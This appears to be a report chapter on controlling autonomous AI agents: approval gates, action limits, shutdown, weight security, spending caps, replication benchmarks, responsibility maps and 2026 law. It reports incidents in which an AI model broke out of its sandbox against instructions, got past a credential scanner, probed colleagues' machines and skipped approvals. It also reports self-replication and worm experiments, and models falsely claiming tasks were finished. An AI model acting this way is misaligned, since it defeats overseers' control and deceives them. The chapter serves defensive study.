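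### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI had let a limited group of staff use it under monitoring, and it then behaved in ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured.

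In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same restrictions, so the sandbox had seemed stronger than it was.

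In another case, the model tried to obtain other participants' private solutions. When a scanner blocked its first attempt to use a credential, the model got past it through steps that could each look acceptable. It said explicitly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around the scanner, but this warning could help only if a person or a monitor read it in time.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions better, because its models tended to lose track of them during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, and it made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

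OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model connected to its user's other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. The same behaviour might have been serious if it had succeeded, so the low rating partly reflects whatever kept the model out.

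OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the company itself, and OpenAI does not say how many cases it replayed or what share the monitor caught. The replay also used known failures, which reveals little about new ones, and the result applies to only one model in internal use. In the same month, hundreds of agents in an OpenAI security evaluation took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

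OpenAI's sequence of steps is still worth copying. The company started with a small group, stopped when something went wrong, and restored autonomy only after adding a control aimed at the failures it had seen.

### Approval and tired reviewers

An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person before it acts, so the delays in the formula no longer matter for that action. It is the natural control for deleting data, publishing, making payments or starting more agents.

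Requiring human approval works badly when it applies to every action. If a researcher's agents run for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, and each agent asks for approval every ten minutes, the researcher will get about 274 requests a day. Reviewing them at a minute each would take more than four and a half hours. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the researcher will see a harmful one roughly every four days. Someone who approves every request without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time, and the agents will finish sooner.

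Reviewers therefore learn that reading the requests is a waste of time. Many requests are also hard to judge because they show a single command without its purpose. Reviewers may eventually switch the requests off, and then a harmful command can run without review.

OpenAI's monitor alerts the user only when a sequence of actions looks wrong, which should mean fewer interruptions. But users can choose to continue after an alert, and they want the job finished. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. It does not report how often users overrode the monitor, or how often they were right to. Those numbers would help show whether users were still reading the alerts.

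The company with the coding agent can reduce reviewers' workload by letting the agent work freely inside a sandbox where its mistakes do little harm, and requiring approval only when something is about to leave the sandbox. One request to merge a finished fix, with the changes and test results attached, is easier to judge than 50 requests to run commands. The company can also occasionally add a harmless test request that a careful reviewer should refuse, and check whether reviewers refuse it.

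### Limits, stages and rollback

A limit on actions stops an agent even if nobody notices a problem. If the coding agent may take 200 actions per task and takes one every two seconds, it stops after six minutes and 40 seconds, however long the monitoring delay is. A limit on running time does the same for an agent that works slowly.

Sub-agents have to share the action limit of the agent that starts them. If an agent limited to 200 actions can start ten others with the same limit, they can take 2,200 actions in total. Sub-agents should also have no more freedom than the agent that started them. In one of the low-severity cases at OpenAI, the long-horizon model started a second coding session with a setting that skips approval requests, although the task did not require it. A rule enforced outside the model could have blocked that setting.

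The drawback is that a limit stops slow agents as well as runaway ones. METR has to check whether a model that failed a task had a large enough budget, and a software company would have to do the same whenever a long job stopped halfway. The company can base the first limit on logs of ordinary tasks and let a person extend it. The agent should not be able to extend it by starting a new session.

Staged execution limits how much an action can affect. The agent works on a copy, automated tests check the result, and the company releases the new version to a few customers before everyone else. The company keeps the previous version at each stage so it can restore it if needed. This suits code well because programmers already keep old versions.

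Rolling back an agent's action cannot retrieve information that others have already seen. OpenAI quickly closed the public post that its long-horizon model had made on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited the post, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 made during another company's test. The content was harmless, but customer data would have spread in the same way.

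### Stopping an agent from outside

Typing "stop" into the agent's chat works only if the agent reads the message and complies. A shutdown mechanism has to work without the agent's cooperation, so it must run on a separate machine, or at least under an account the agent cannot access.

Another of OpenAI's low-severity cases shows why, although nothing suggests that the model was trying to avoid oversight. The model's commands kept hanging, so it issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. If it had run, the model could have switched off a monitor running under the same account while trying to clear a fault.

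The quickest way to stop the coding agent is probably to cut its connection to the model. The agent's program gets each action from the company's model server, so the loop cannot continue once the server refuses its requests. Refusing requests also stops any sub-agents that use the same server, provided the company can identify them. But scripts that are already running can continue without the model, so staff also have to end those processes, cancel scheduled jobs and revoke the agent's credentials, including any it has created.

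The company should practise stopping the agent during a harmless task and measure the enforcement delay in the formula, which is the time from the order to the last recorded action. This may be much longer than it takes to press a button. The exercise should include a weekend, and someone on duty must have the authority to stop the agent without first finding a manager.

An abrupt stop can itself cause damage, for instance by leaving a database half-updated. If staff expect this, they will hesitate to stop the agent, which lengthens the decision delay. Work is safer to interrupt when it is divided into small steps that either finish completely or have no effect. An automatic pause is also easier to accept than a permanent shutdown, because a false alarm delays the work by a few minutes and the agent can resume where it stopped. The pause should last until a person lifts it.

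## Compute, model weights and money

The company can stop the coding agent by cutting off its access to the model, because the company supplies the model. It also supplies the hardware and pays the bills. To carry on without the company, the agent would need its own weights or access to another model, a machine to run on, and either money or a way to use these things without paying.

### What a copy consists of

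A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the machine or machines that run it. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion weights, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Even compressed to half a byte each, 5 trillion weights would take up 2.5 terabytes and need 32 of those GPUs.

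Besides model weights, an agent consists of its instructions, tools, saved notes and the program that runs its loop. These files are usually tiny compared with the weights, and almost any computer can hold them. An agent can therefore continue running elsewhere in several ways.

| What the agent copies | What model the copy uses | What else it needs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its software and its own weights | The same one | Hardware that can run the model | Whoever controls the hardware |
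| Its software only | Another model, with public weights | Hardware that can run that model | Whoever controls the hardware |
| Its software only | A model hosted by some company | An ordinary computer and an account or key | Whoever controls the computer, or the company that hosts the model |

Protecting the weights stops an agent from copying its own model elsewhere, but the agent could still copy its software to a cheap server and send requests to someone else's model.

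This changes the fault tree for the coding agent, in which every route required the weights to leave the network. If a copy can run on another model, W becomes W OR M, where M is access to another model. Anyone can download some fairly capable models, so the probability of M is close to 1. Guarding the company's own weights therefore no longer blocks the top event.

Whether such a copy is still the same agent is partly a matter of definition. It has the same instructions and notes, but it runs on a different model, which may be less capable or lack the propensity that led to the escape. So the company should still protect its weights, particularly if its model is better than anything available to the public.

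### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, is the most detailed public breakdown of these requirements. AISI used a modified fault tree analysis to divide autonomous replication into four domains, then wrote 20 task families to test them. (Its announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.) AISI tested seven models in sandboxes, mostly with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud companies, and charted the results of the best five.

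| Domain | An example task | How the leading models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy model weights to another server despite security measures | They struggled with the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks | They were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency but failed the identity check |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy on another machine, which then has to do the same | They struggled |
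| Persistence | Build a system for directing a network of machines | They struggled to set up agents that would keep running reliably |

The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. AISI used pass@10, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so the scores are easy to misread. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of at least one success in ten. Ten attempts is a fair allowance for starting a server, which an agent can retry freely, but may be too many for a bank application, which the bank may close after one bad document.

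The identity check was the clearest barrier. The models had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card that would pass a simple "know your customer" check, the kind banks use to verify a customer's identity. All the models failed, and some of their cards were crude drawings. AISI expected this to change soon because image generators had improved since the tests. The models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money.

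Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed unethical, so the scores could understate what a more compliant model would do. The scores could also overstate what models can do with real services, because the simulated ones were simpler. AISI concluded from the suite only that a model that cannot do all the parts probably cannot replicate. A model that can do all of them might still fail to combine them.

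### From separate tasks to whole runs

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that scores on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations rose quickly, from below 5% for the best model of early 2023 to above 60% for two models of summer 2025. The models were still better at the early steps, obtaining money and compute, than at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. It had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

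Some tests of replication measure much less than the name suggests. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) gave eight models five tasks each, and the models completed 26 of the 40. The agents had to copy their own code or program file, start a background process, schedule a restart and place a copy in a neighbouring container (an isolated compartment on the same system). By default, each container had about one gigabyte of disk space, too little for the weights of a large model, so the test covers copying an agent's software but not its weights. It also leaves out obtaining money and compute, because financial access was too complicated to simulate.

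In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still said that current systems could not combine several such capabilities over long periods in real environments. Three months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Palisade Research, reported agents that completed the whole sequence in a laboratory. The researchers told each agent to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

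| Model that ran the agent | Successes | Runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (public weights) | 9 | 47 | 19% | 7% |
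| Qwen3.6-27B (public weights) | 16 | 48 | 33% | 27% |

The published rates exclude refusals, which makes sense in a study of capability. The last column is closer to what would happen if someone gave the models these instructions. But refusals offer little lasting protection in models with public weights because, according to AISI, cheap techniques can remove them.

The 81% measures how well Claude could break into a weakly defended server and set up a model whose files it already had. It does not mean that Claude could escape from Anthropic, because hosted models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights. Their agents installed a copy of Qwen instead. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face rather than copying them from the first machine, without any suggestion from the researchers.

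Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one prompt and did not intervene again. In two hours and 41 minutes, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. Each copy had its own weights and could run without the machine it came from, so switching off the first would not have stopped the rest. The larger Qwen model became less reliable at later steps, succeeding in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third.

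The researchers made much of this easy. Each server had one planted weakness and no other defences, and the agents knew which machine to attack. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* adds that a real rogue agent would itself have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough GPUs. It also describes a simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours. That figure assumes an unlimited supply of equally easy targets, and Palisade calls it an upper limit.

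Some developers had already stopped treating replication as a reason to hold back a model. Anthropic originally made it a trigger for stronger safeguards in its safety policy, then reduced it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. Both companies made these decisions before the 81% result, which gives them a reason to reconsider.

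### Cheaper machines and smaller models

An agent that hijacks computers does not need to pay for them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm run by an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on a single GPU. According to CleverHans, the research group's website, each compromised machine provides computing power or reach for further attacks. Ordinary worms such as WannaCry, which spread to 150 countries in 2017, exploit a fixed weakness that a software update can repair. In an experiment on an isolated network, the AI-run worm looked for different weaknesses as it spread, so no single update would have stopped it.

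GPUs are still scarce enough to limit where such a worm could run. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined whether it could use household devices instead. They found that an agent using a model with 9 billion weights could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

Nolan reports that the researchers split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which each cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. The set cost about $825 and had 60 gigabytes of memory. No box could hold the model alone, but together they ran it slowly. Presumably an owner who unplugged one box would have interrupted the model until another box replaced it.

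In a separate experiment, an AI worm started on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models small enough for cheap hardware completed many of the individual steps but could not combine them. Leaving notes for later copies raised success at the setup task from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

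Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objects that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the prompts told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are good objections to the idea that rogue AI will soon spread widely across household devices. They do not affect the finding that cheap hardware can run a useful model, which matters to anyone who hopes to contain replication by monitoring data centres.

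### Earning money

An agent that rents its hardware has to keep paying for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that can economically sustain and extend its own operation without people. The paper calls this a near-term possibility and notes that users have already tried agents on trading and freelance work. These attempts don't show that agents can make a profit, and an agent that supports itself would also have to cover the cost of its model and servers.

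The best-known test of an agent in business is Anthropic's Project Vend. In 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, setting prices, ordering stock and dealing with customers. It lost money in the first trial, partly because it sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. A second trial with newer models went better. In both trials, people supplied the premises, the accounts and the physical labour, and the customers were mostly Anthropic's own staff. So even a profit would have been weak evidence that an agent could survive without an operator.

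An agent may not need an honest business to get money. Fraud can cost very little, and RepliBench included persuading people to hand over money. Some plans need no income at all, since Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package without any. Tests of earning are therefore most informative about copies that must rent their hardware for months.

### When copies multiply

In November 2024, METR introduced the rogue replication threat model. According to Air and colleagues' summary, it treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. One such agent might do little harm, but it could multiply into thousands if each copy can pay for more copies before someone shuts it down.

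Suppose every copy spends its whole profit on setting up new ones. Then:

monthly growth = (revenue per copy − running cost per copy) ÷ start-up cost per copy − share of copies shut down each month

Suppose, as an invented example, that each copy earns $3,000 a month, costs $2,000 a month to run, and costs $5,000 to set up. Each copy's monthly profit of $1,000 pays for a fifth of a new one, so if nobody shuts any down, the number of copies grows by 20% a month. It doubles in just under four months, and one copy becomes about nine in a year.

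| Change | Monthly growth |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Start-up cost rises to $10,000 | 10% |
| Running cost rises by $500 | 10% |
| Running cost rises by $1,000 | 0% |
| Revenue falls by $1,000 | 0% |
| Defenders shut down 20% of copies a month | 0% |
| Start-up cost rises to $10,000 and defenders shut down 10% of copies a month | 0% |

An extra $1,000 in monthly running cost stops growth, while an extra $5,000 in start-up cost only halves it. Making accounts harder to open cannot stop growth on its own if they work indefinitely once opened. It does make every later shutdown more effective, because the agent has to pay the higher start-up cost again to replace each lost copy.

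The formula leaves out competition. If a thousand copies bid for the same freelance jobs, revenue per copy will fall, and growth may stop even if defenders do nothing. The formula also assumes that the copies aim to multiply or have instructions to. An agent whose only goal is to keep one server running might save its profit.

Money matters much less for hijacked machines, where growth depends on how many new machines each copy takes over before someone removes it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports a success rate of roughly 37% for a full attack in one worm experiment. At that rate, a worm spreads if each copy gets three attempts, which produce 1.11 new copies on average, but dies out if each gets only two, which produce 0.74. Defenders could therefore stop it without blocking every attack, as long as they found copies quickly enough. But Zhou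 and Freeman expect a population on household devices to double within days, and few people check devices such as televisions for intruders.

### Keeping the weights in

How strongly a company should protect its weights depends on who might want them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) proposes five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against priority operations by the most capable states. Because the coding agent already has an account inside the network, the company needs controls that also work against insiders, such as letting very few accounts read the weights and requiring a second person to approve any export.

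A cap on outgoing data is a useful second barrier because weights are large. Without a cap, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send the 54-gigabyte model in about seven minutes and the 2.5-terabyte model in about five and a half hours.

Even without a cap, a transfer this large may attract attention. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for every hacked machine would be very noticeable. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports similar doubts about very large models.

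This point is fair for a company that knows what its traffic normally looks like, but less reassuring for a network that sends backups of that size every night. If the weights are public, the new machine can download them directly, as some of Palisade's agents did. The original company would then see, at most, the agent's small software files leaving its network.

### Checks on who rents a computer

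Cloud companies can require customers to pass an identity document check before renting hardware. When RepliBench came out, this would have stopped all the models that AISI tested. Providers cannot rely on it for long, because passing the check depended on making convincing images, and image generators keep improving. Comparing a document with an official register would be a stronger check than judging how it looks.

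Checking every customer is expensive and annoys the honest ones, so a provider may prefer to check only those who rent a lot of computing power. This could work for agents running very large models, because such a model needs dozens of GPUs together and few private customers rent that many. But it would miss an agent running Qwen3.6-27B, which needed only one GPU in Palisade's tests. A copy that uses a hosted model doesn't need a GPU, so the company hosting the model would have to do the checking.

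An agent also needs only one provider that does not check. If nine companies ask for documents and a tenth takes cryptocurrency without questions, the agent can go to the tenth. Checks at the other nine may still raise the agent's costs, since a provider that asks no questions can charge more, but they do not prevent the purchase.

AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the ordinary financial system "without human enablers". An agent might look for such a person and pay them to open an account with genuine documents. The helper need not know that they are working for an AI system, and the identity check would succeed because the person is real.

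Helpers have drawbacks for the agent, however. In the growth example, a helper who charged each copy $500 a month would halve the growth rate, and one who charged $1,000 would stop growth entirely. The agent also needs enough money to pay the first helper before it can earn through the account. And a helper can keep the money, close the account or talk to the police. To take advantage of these drawbacks, the provider has to keep monitoring accounts after sign-up. For example, if one person opens 30 accounts that all run the same software, the provider could ask that person what the accounts are for.

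### Finding unauthorised models

The software company can look for unauthorised models on its own machines by comparing GPU activity with a list of staff-approved jobs. If a GPU is busy on Saturday night with no approved job, staff should find out why. This check works even if the agent copied only its software and downloaded a public model, as long as the model runs on the company's hardware. The company should keep the list where its agents cannot edit it.

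A cloud provider has a harder task, because thousands of its customers run models for ordinary reasons and may be entitled to privacy about what the models do. Suppose 20,000 customers run models and ten of them are rogue agents. A detector that catches 90% of the rogue agents and flags 1% of everyone else would flag nine rogue agents and about 200 honest customers, so fewer than one alert in 20 would be correct. The provider could reasonably ask every flagged customer for further identification, but it could not reasonably switch them all off.

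Detection is weakest on machines that nobody administers. A company may notice a new program on its servers, but the owner of a hijacked TV box might only notice that films stutter. Manufacturers can help by shipping each device with its own password and automatic security updates. These measures are easier to justify because their main purpose would be to stop ordinary malware.

### Limits on spending

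An operator controls the money it gives an agent much more tightly than the money an agent might earn. If the coding agent needs about $40 of rented servers a day for tests, the company can set that as a hard cap. The agent could spend at most $1,200 over 30 days, too little for even one copy in the growth example. The company also needs a cap on total spending across all its agents, as it does for outgoing data. A budget alert can't replace a cap, because spending continues until somebody reads the alert.

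Limiting the number of machines also helps, because an agent can make copies of itself on hardware that its operator has already paid for. Air and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when given access to a cluster of machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) later added a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down services that agents set up. A quota on running copies, enforced by the cluster itself, would limit the damage whether an agent was trying to preserve itself or just keep a service available.

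Payment approval works best when a person approves each recipient rather than each payment. Suppose the bakery's agent buys advertising. The owner can approve the advertising company once and set a limit of $20 a day. The agent can then buy ads without asking each day, but it needs a new approval to pay anyone else, such as to hire a helper or rent a server. Approving the recipient isn't enough for large online shops that sell almost everything, so the owner would also have to restrict what the agent can buy there.

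Operators should also keep an agent's income separate from the money it can spend. If the bakery lets its agent sell cakes online, the payments can go straight to the owner's bank account, which the agent has no permission to draw on. The agent's sales then wouldn't give it more money to spend.

These limits are becoming more important as operators connect agents to payment systems. AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for AI agents by how much freedom they give the agent. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions rather than only read and analyse data.

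An operator can't limit spending from a cryptocurrency wallet it doesn't know about, and the models in RepliBench already handled cryptocurrency transactions well. But the agent first has to get money into the wallet and then find someone who will accept it. The operator can block the first transfer by limiting whom the agent may pay, and exchanges and cloud companies can check the identity of whoever makes the later ones.

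## Who must apply the controls

The company can cap the coding agent's budget because it owns the account. Other controls belong to people who have never heard of the agent, such as the cloud provider that might rent it a server or the stranger whose machine it might hijack. The model's developer may not know what access the company has given the agent.

### A map of responsibilities

The table shows what each party could do about each enabler, whether or not any law obliges it to.

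| Enabler | AI developer | Deploying organisation | Cloud provider | Payment firm | Targeted third party | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Seal its own tests | Block outside addresses by default | Disconnect a rented machine | – | Secure its public systems | Set isolation rules for risky tests |
| Credentials | Keep live keys out of tests | Issue narrow tokens that expire | Offer tokens that customers can narrow | Cancel stolen cards | Revoke stolen keys | Publish identity standards |
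| Autonomous execution | Refuse the agent's requests to the model | Set action limits and approvals | Shut down the machine | – | Slow or block automated visitors | Require incident reports |
| Compute and weights | Guard the weights | Limit servers and copies | Check who is renting | – | Keep intruders off its machines | Require checks on large renters |
| Money | – | Cap the budget | Refuse anonymous payment | Verify account holders and stop suspicious transfers | Confirm unusual requests for payment | Apply fraud rules to agents' accounts |

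The developer's column is written for a developer that hosts the model. A developer that has published the weights can no longer refuse requests or guard anything, and nobody else takes over those two controls.

Some other controls have no clear owner even for hosted models. When a supplier runs a developer's tests, either one could check that the test environment is sealed. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their environment was sealed. If the contract doesn't name who must check, each side can easily leave the job to the other.

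Another control is telling the victim. OpenAI documented the Medicare incident 29 days before it emailed the agency that ran the portal. The agency could have acted sooner if someone at OpenAI had been responsible for warning outsiders within a day or two.

Nobody is responsible for looking at the whole chain either. Suppose a copy of the agent rents a server, pays a helper $500 and sends requests to a hosted model. The cloud provider sees a busy server, the payment firm sees a small transfer and the model's host sees a customer writing code. Each of these is ordinary, so the three companies have no routine reason to share this information, and they may have good privacy reasons not to.

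### Outside the operator's own systems

While the agent runs on the company's machines, one administrator can remove all five enablers. Once a copy runs elsewhere, the company can still revoke its own credentials and refuse requests to its own model server. Responsibility for everything else shifts to whoever owns the hardware, the account or the network connection, because they have the power to switch it off and the company has to ask them to do so.

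Asking providers to shut down an AI's copies is slow, and every request has to succeed because one surviving copy may be enough for the AI to start again. Suppose ten copies run with ten different providers, and each provider has a 90% chance of shutting its copy down within a day. If the providers act independently, the chance that all ten copies are gone after a day is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The operator still has most of the knowledge needed for a shutdown, because it has the logs and knows what keys the agent held. It must then pass this on quickly, in enough detail for someone outside the organisation to find the right machine. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before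 anyone detects the risk. This is a strong reason to do most of the work while a single organisation can still do it.

### Keeping track of agents

A company can't withdraw access that it has forgotten about, so the work starts with an inventory. The coding agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Fix bugs in the booking software |
| Owner | Head of engineering |
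| Model | Name, version and date of the last review |
| Network access | Internal package server and code server |
| Credentials | One-hour token for one repository, and a cloud key during tests |
| Autonomous execution | 200 actions per task, no sub-agents |
| Compute and money | One machine, and $40 a day for test servers |
| Can pass work to | The release agent |
| Who can cut it off | The engineer on call |

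Teams will forget to register some agents. Every agent needs a model, so the company can look for the missing ones by comparing the inventory with its model bills and model server logs. An unexplained charge may come from an agent that somebody set up for a trial and never switched off.

When a team requests more access for an agent, the reviewer should see the agent's whole entry as it would look after the change, and the entries of any agents that can receive its work. A request form usually shows only the new item, which is how the coding agent's access could build up between March and June without anyone objecting. A reviewer who saw the full entry might have stopped the buildup.

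The entry also names someone who can withdraw the agent's access without asking permission. This person should not have a deadline that depends on the agent, and a deputy has to cover nights and holidays.

A new model calls for a new review even if no permission has changed. The company may not notice the change if an outside developer hosts and updates the model. The company can ask for a version that will not change, or review the inventory again after every update notice.

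The company can test all this with drills. It can pick an agent at random, revoke all the access listed in the agent's inventory entry, and see whether the agent can still do anything. Any access that still works was missing from the inventory. During a drill, the company should also call the cloud provider's emergency number to measure how long it takes to reach a person who can shut down a machine.

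### Emergency plans

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in developers' safety frameworks. They want governments and developers to agree on how to define these incidents and on criteria for detecting them. They also want developers to write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and governments to consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm.

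The missing threshold is partly a result of the disagreement over which capabilities matter. Enablers may offer a more practical trigger, because staff can often observe them directly. The software company could use rules such as these:

- If the agent uses access that nobody granted, the engineer on call pauses it.
- If it enters somebody else's system, the company tells the owner the same day.
- If a copy runs on hardware that the company can't switch off, the company calls the provider and the authorities at once.

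None of these rules requires anyone to decide whether the agent is misaligned. The last one would sometimes cause a false alarm, but that would waste only a phone call.

Later plans deal more with what governments should do. Gruetzemacher observed in May 2026 that very little work addresses what happens after a system begins to operate outside human control. His framework separates response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) from resilience (infrastructure and institutions prepared in advance). *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) looks at China, which classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and can therefore apply its existing emergency system of prevention, warning, response and recovery. A Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

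The United States has less in place, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS describes the federal AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that leaves questions open about implementation and authorities. It wants the government to build its capacity to detect emerging risks, adapt policy quickly and contain serious incidents.

Officials now have some exercises to learn from. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee and recommended a US response. Such exercises can show whether senior officials agree on what to do, but they are little help in predicting whether a hosting company would act on a request from those officials in the middle of the night, so companies need their own drills.

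### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU *Code of Practice* is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it covers are mandatory. Its safety chapter gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the Act, as the chairs who led its drafting explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers who follow the chapter must always assess loss of control. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes a cycle in which a developer identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and if not, adds safeguards and repeats the process. The analysis must cover the model's capabilities and propensities, and its affordances, such as access to tools.

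California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But the law defines the catastrophic risk behind those thresholds by its outcome, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" is one way this could happen.

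Access is a smaller part of the California law. Developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months.

New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) is mostly the same as California's law, with the same thresholds and nearly all the same definitions. However, it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Both laws require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new office in the state's Department of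 Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could ask about agents' access without passing another law.

Illinois goes further on verification. SB 315 is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Earlier rules mostly rely on documents that developers write about themselves, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text legislators considered before the governor signed the bill, also requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior staff to carry them out. That comes close to requiring a named person who can withdraw access.

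| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Capabilities | Outcomes | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU *Code of Practice* | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Developer assesses them | Developer judges whether the risk is acceptable | One of the sources of risk to assess |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer sets thresholds | Deaths and damage define catastrophic risk | Mainly security of the weights and internal use |
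| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, though the regulator can ask for more |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus an audit of internal controls |

None of the four lists the access that an agent may not have. The EU code comes closest to regulating access, but a developer that finds the risk too high can choose how to reduce it. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements, and the developer writes the framework. If the framework doesn't cover which internal agents hold which credentials, the auditor may have little to compare the developer's practice against.

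The state laws require developers to report an incident only if it counts as a critical safety incident, which must involve death, bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare incident and the intrusions during Anthropic's tests probably don't qualify on the published facts. When an incident does qualify, the developer must report it to a state agency, but these laws don't require it to tell the organisation whose systems the agent entered. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may fill part of that gap.

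The laws also leave out most of the parties in the map. The software company has no duties under them unless it trains a very large model, and cloud providers and payment firms have none in those roles. California's definition of deployment doesn't cover a developer giving a model to a supplier mainly for evaluation, so the supplier's tests don't trigger the publication duties that come with a release. Several of the 2026 intrusions happened in such tests. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which includes some of the highest-stakes uses.

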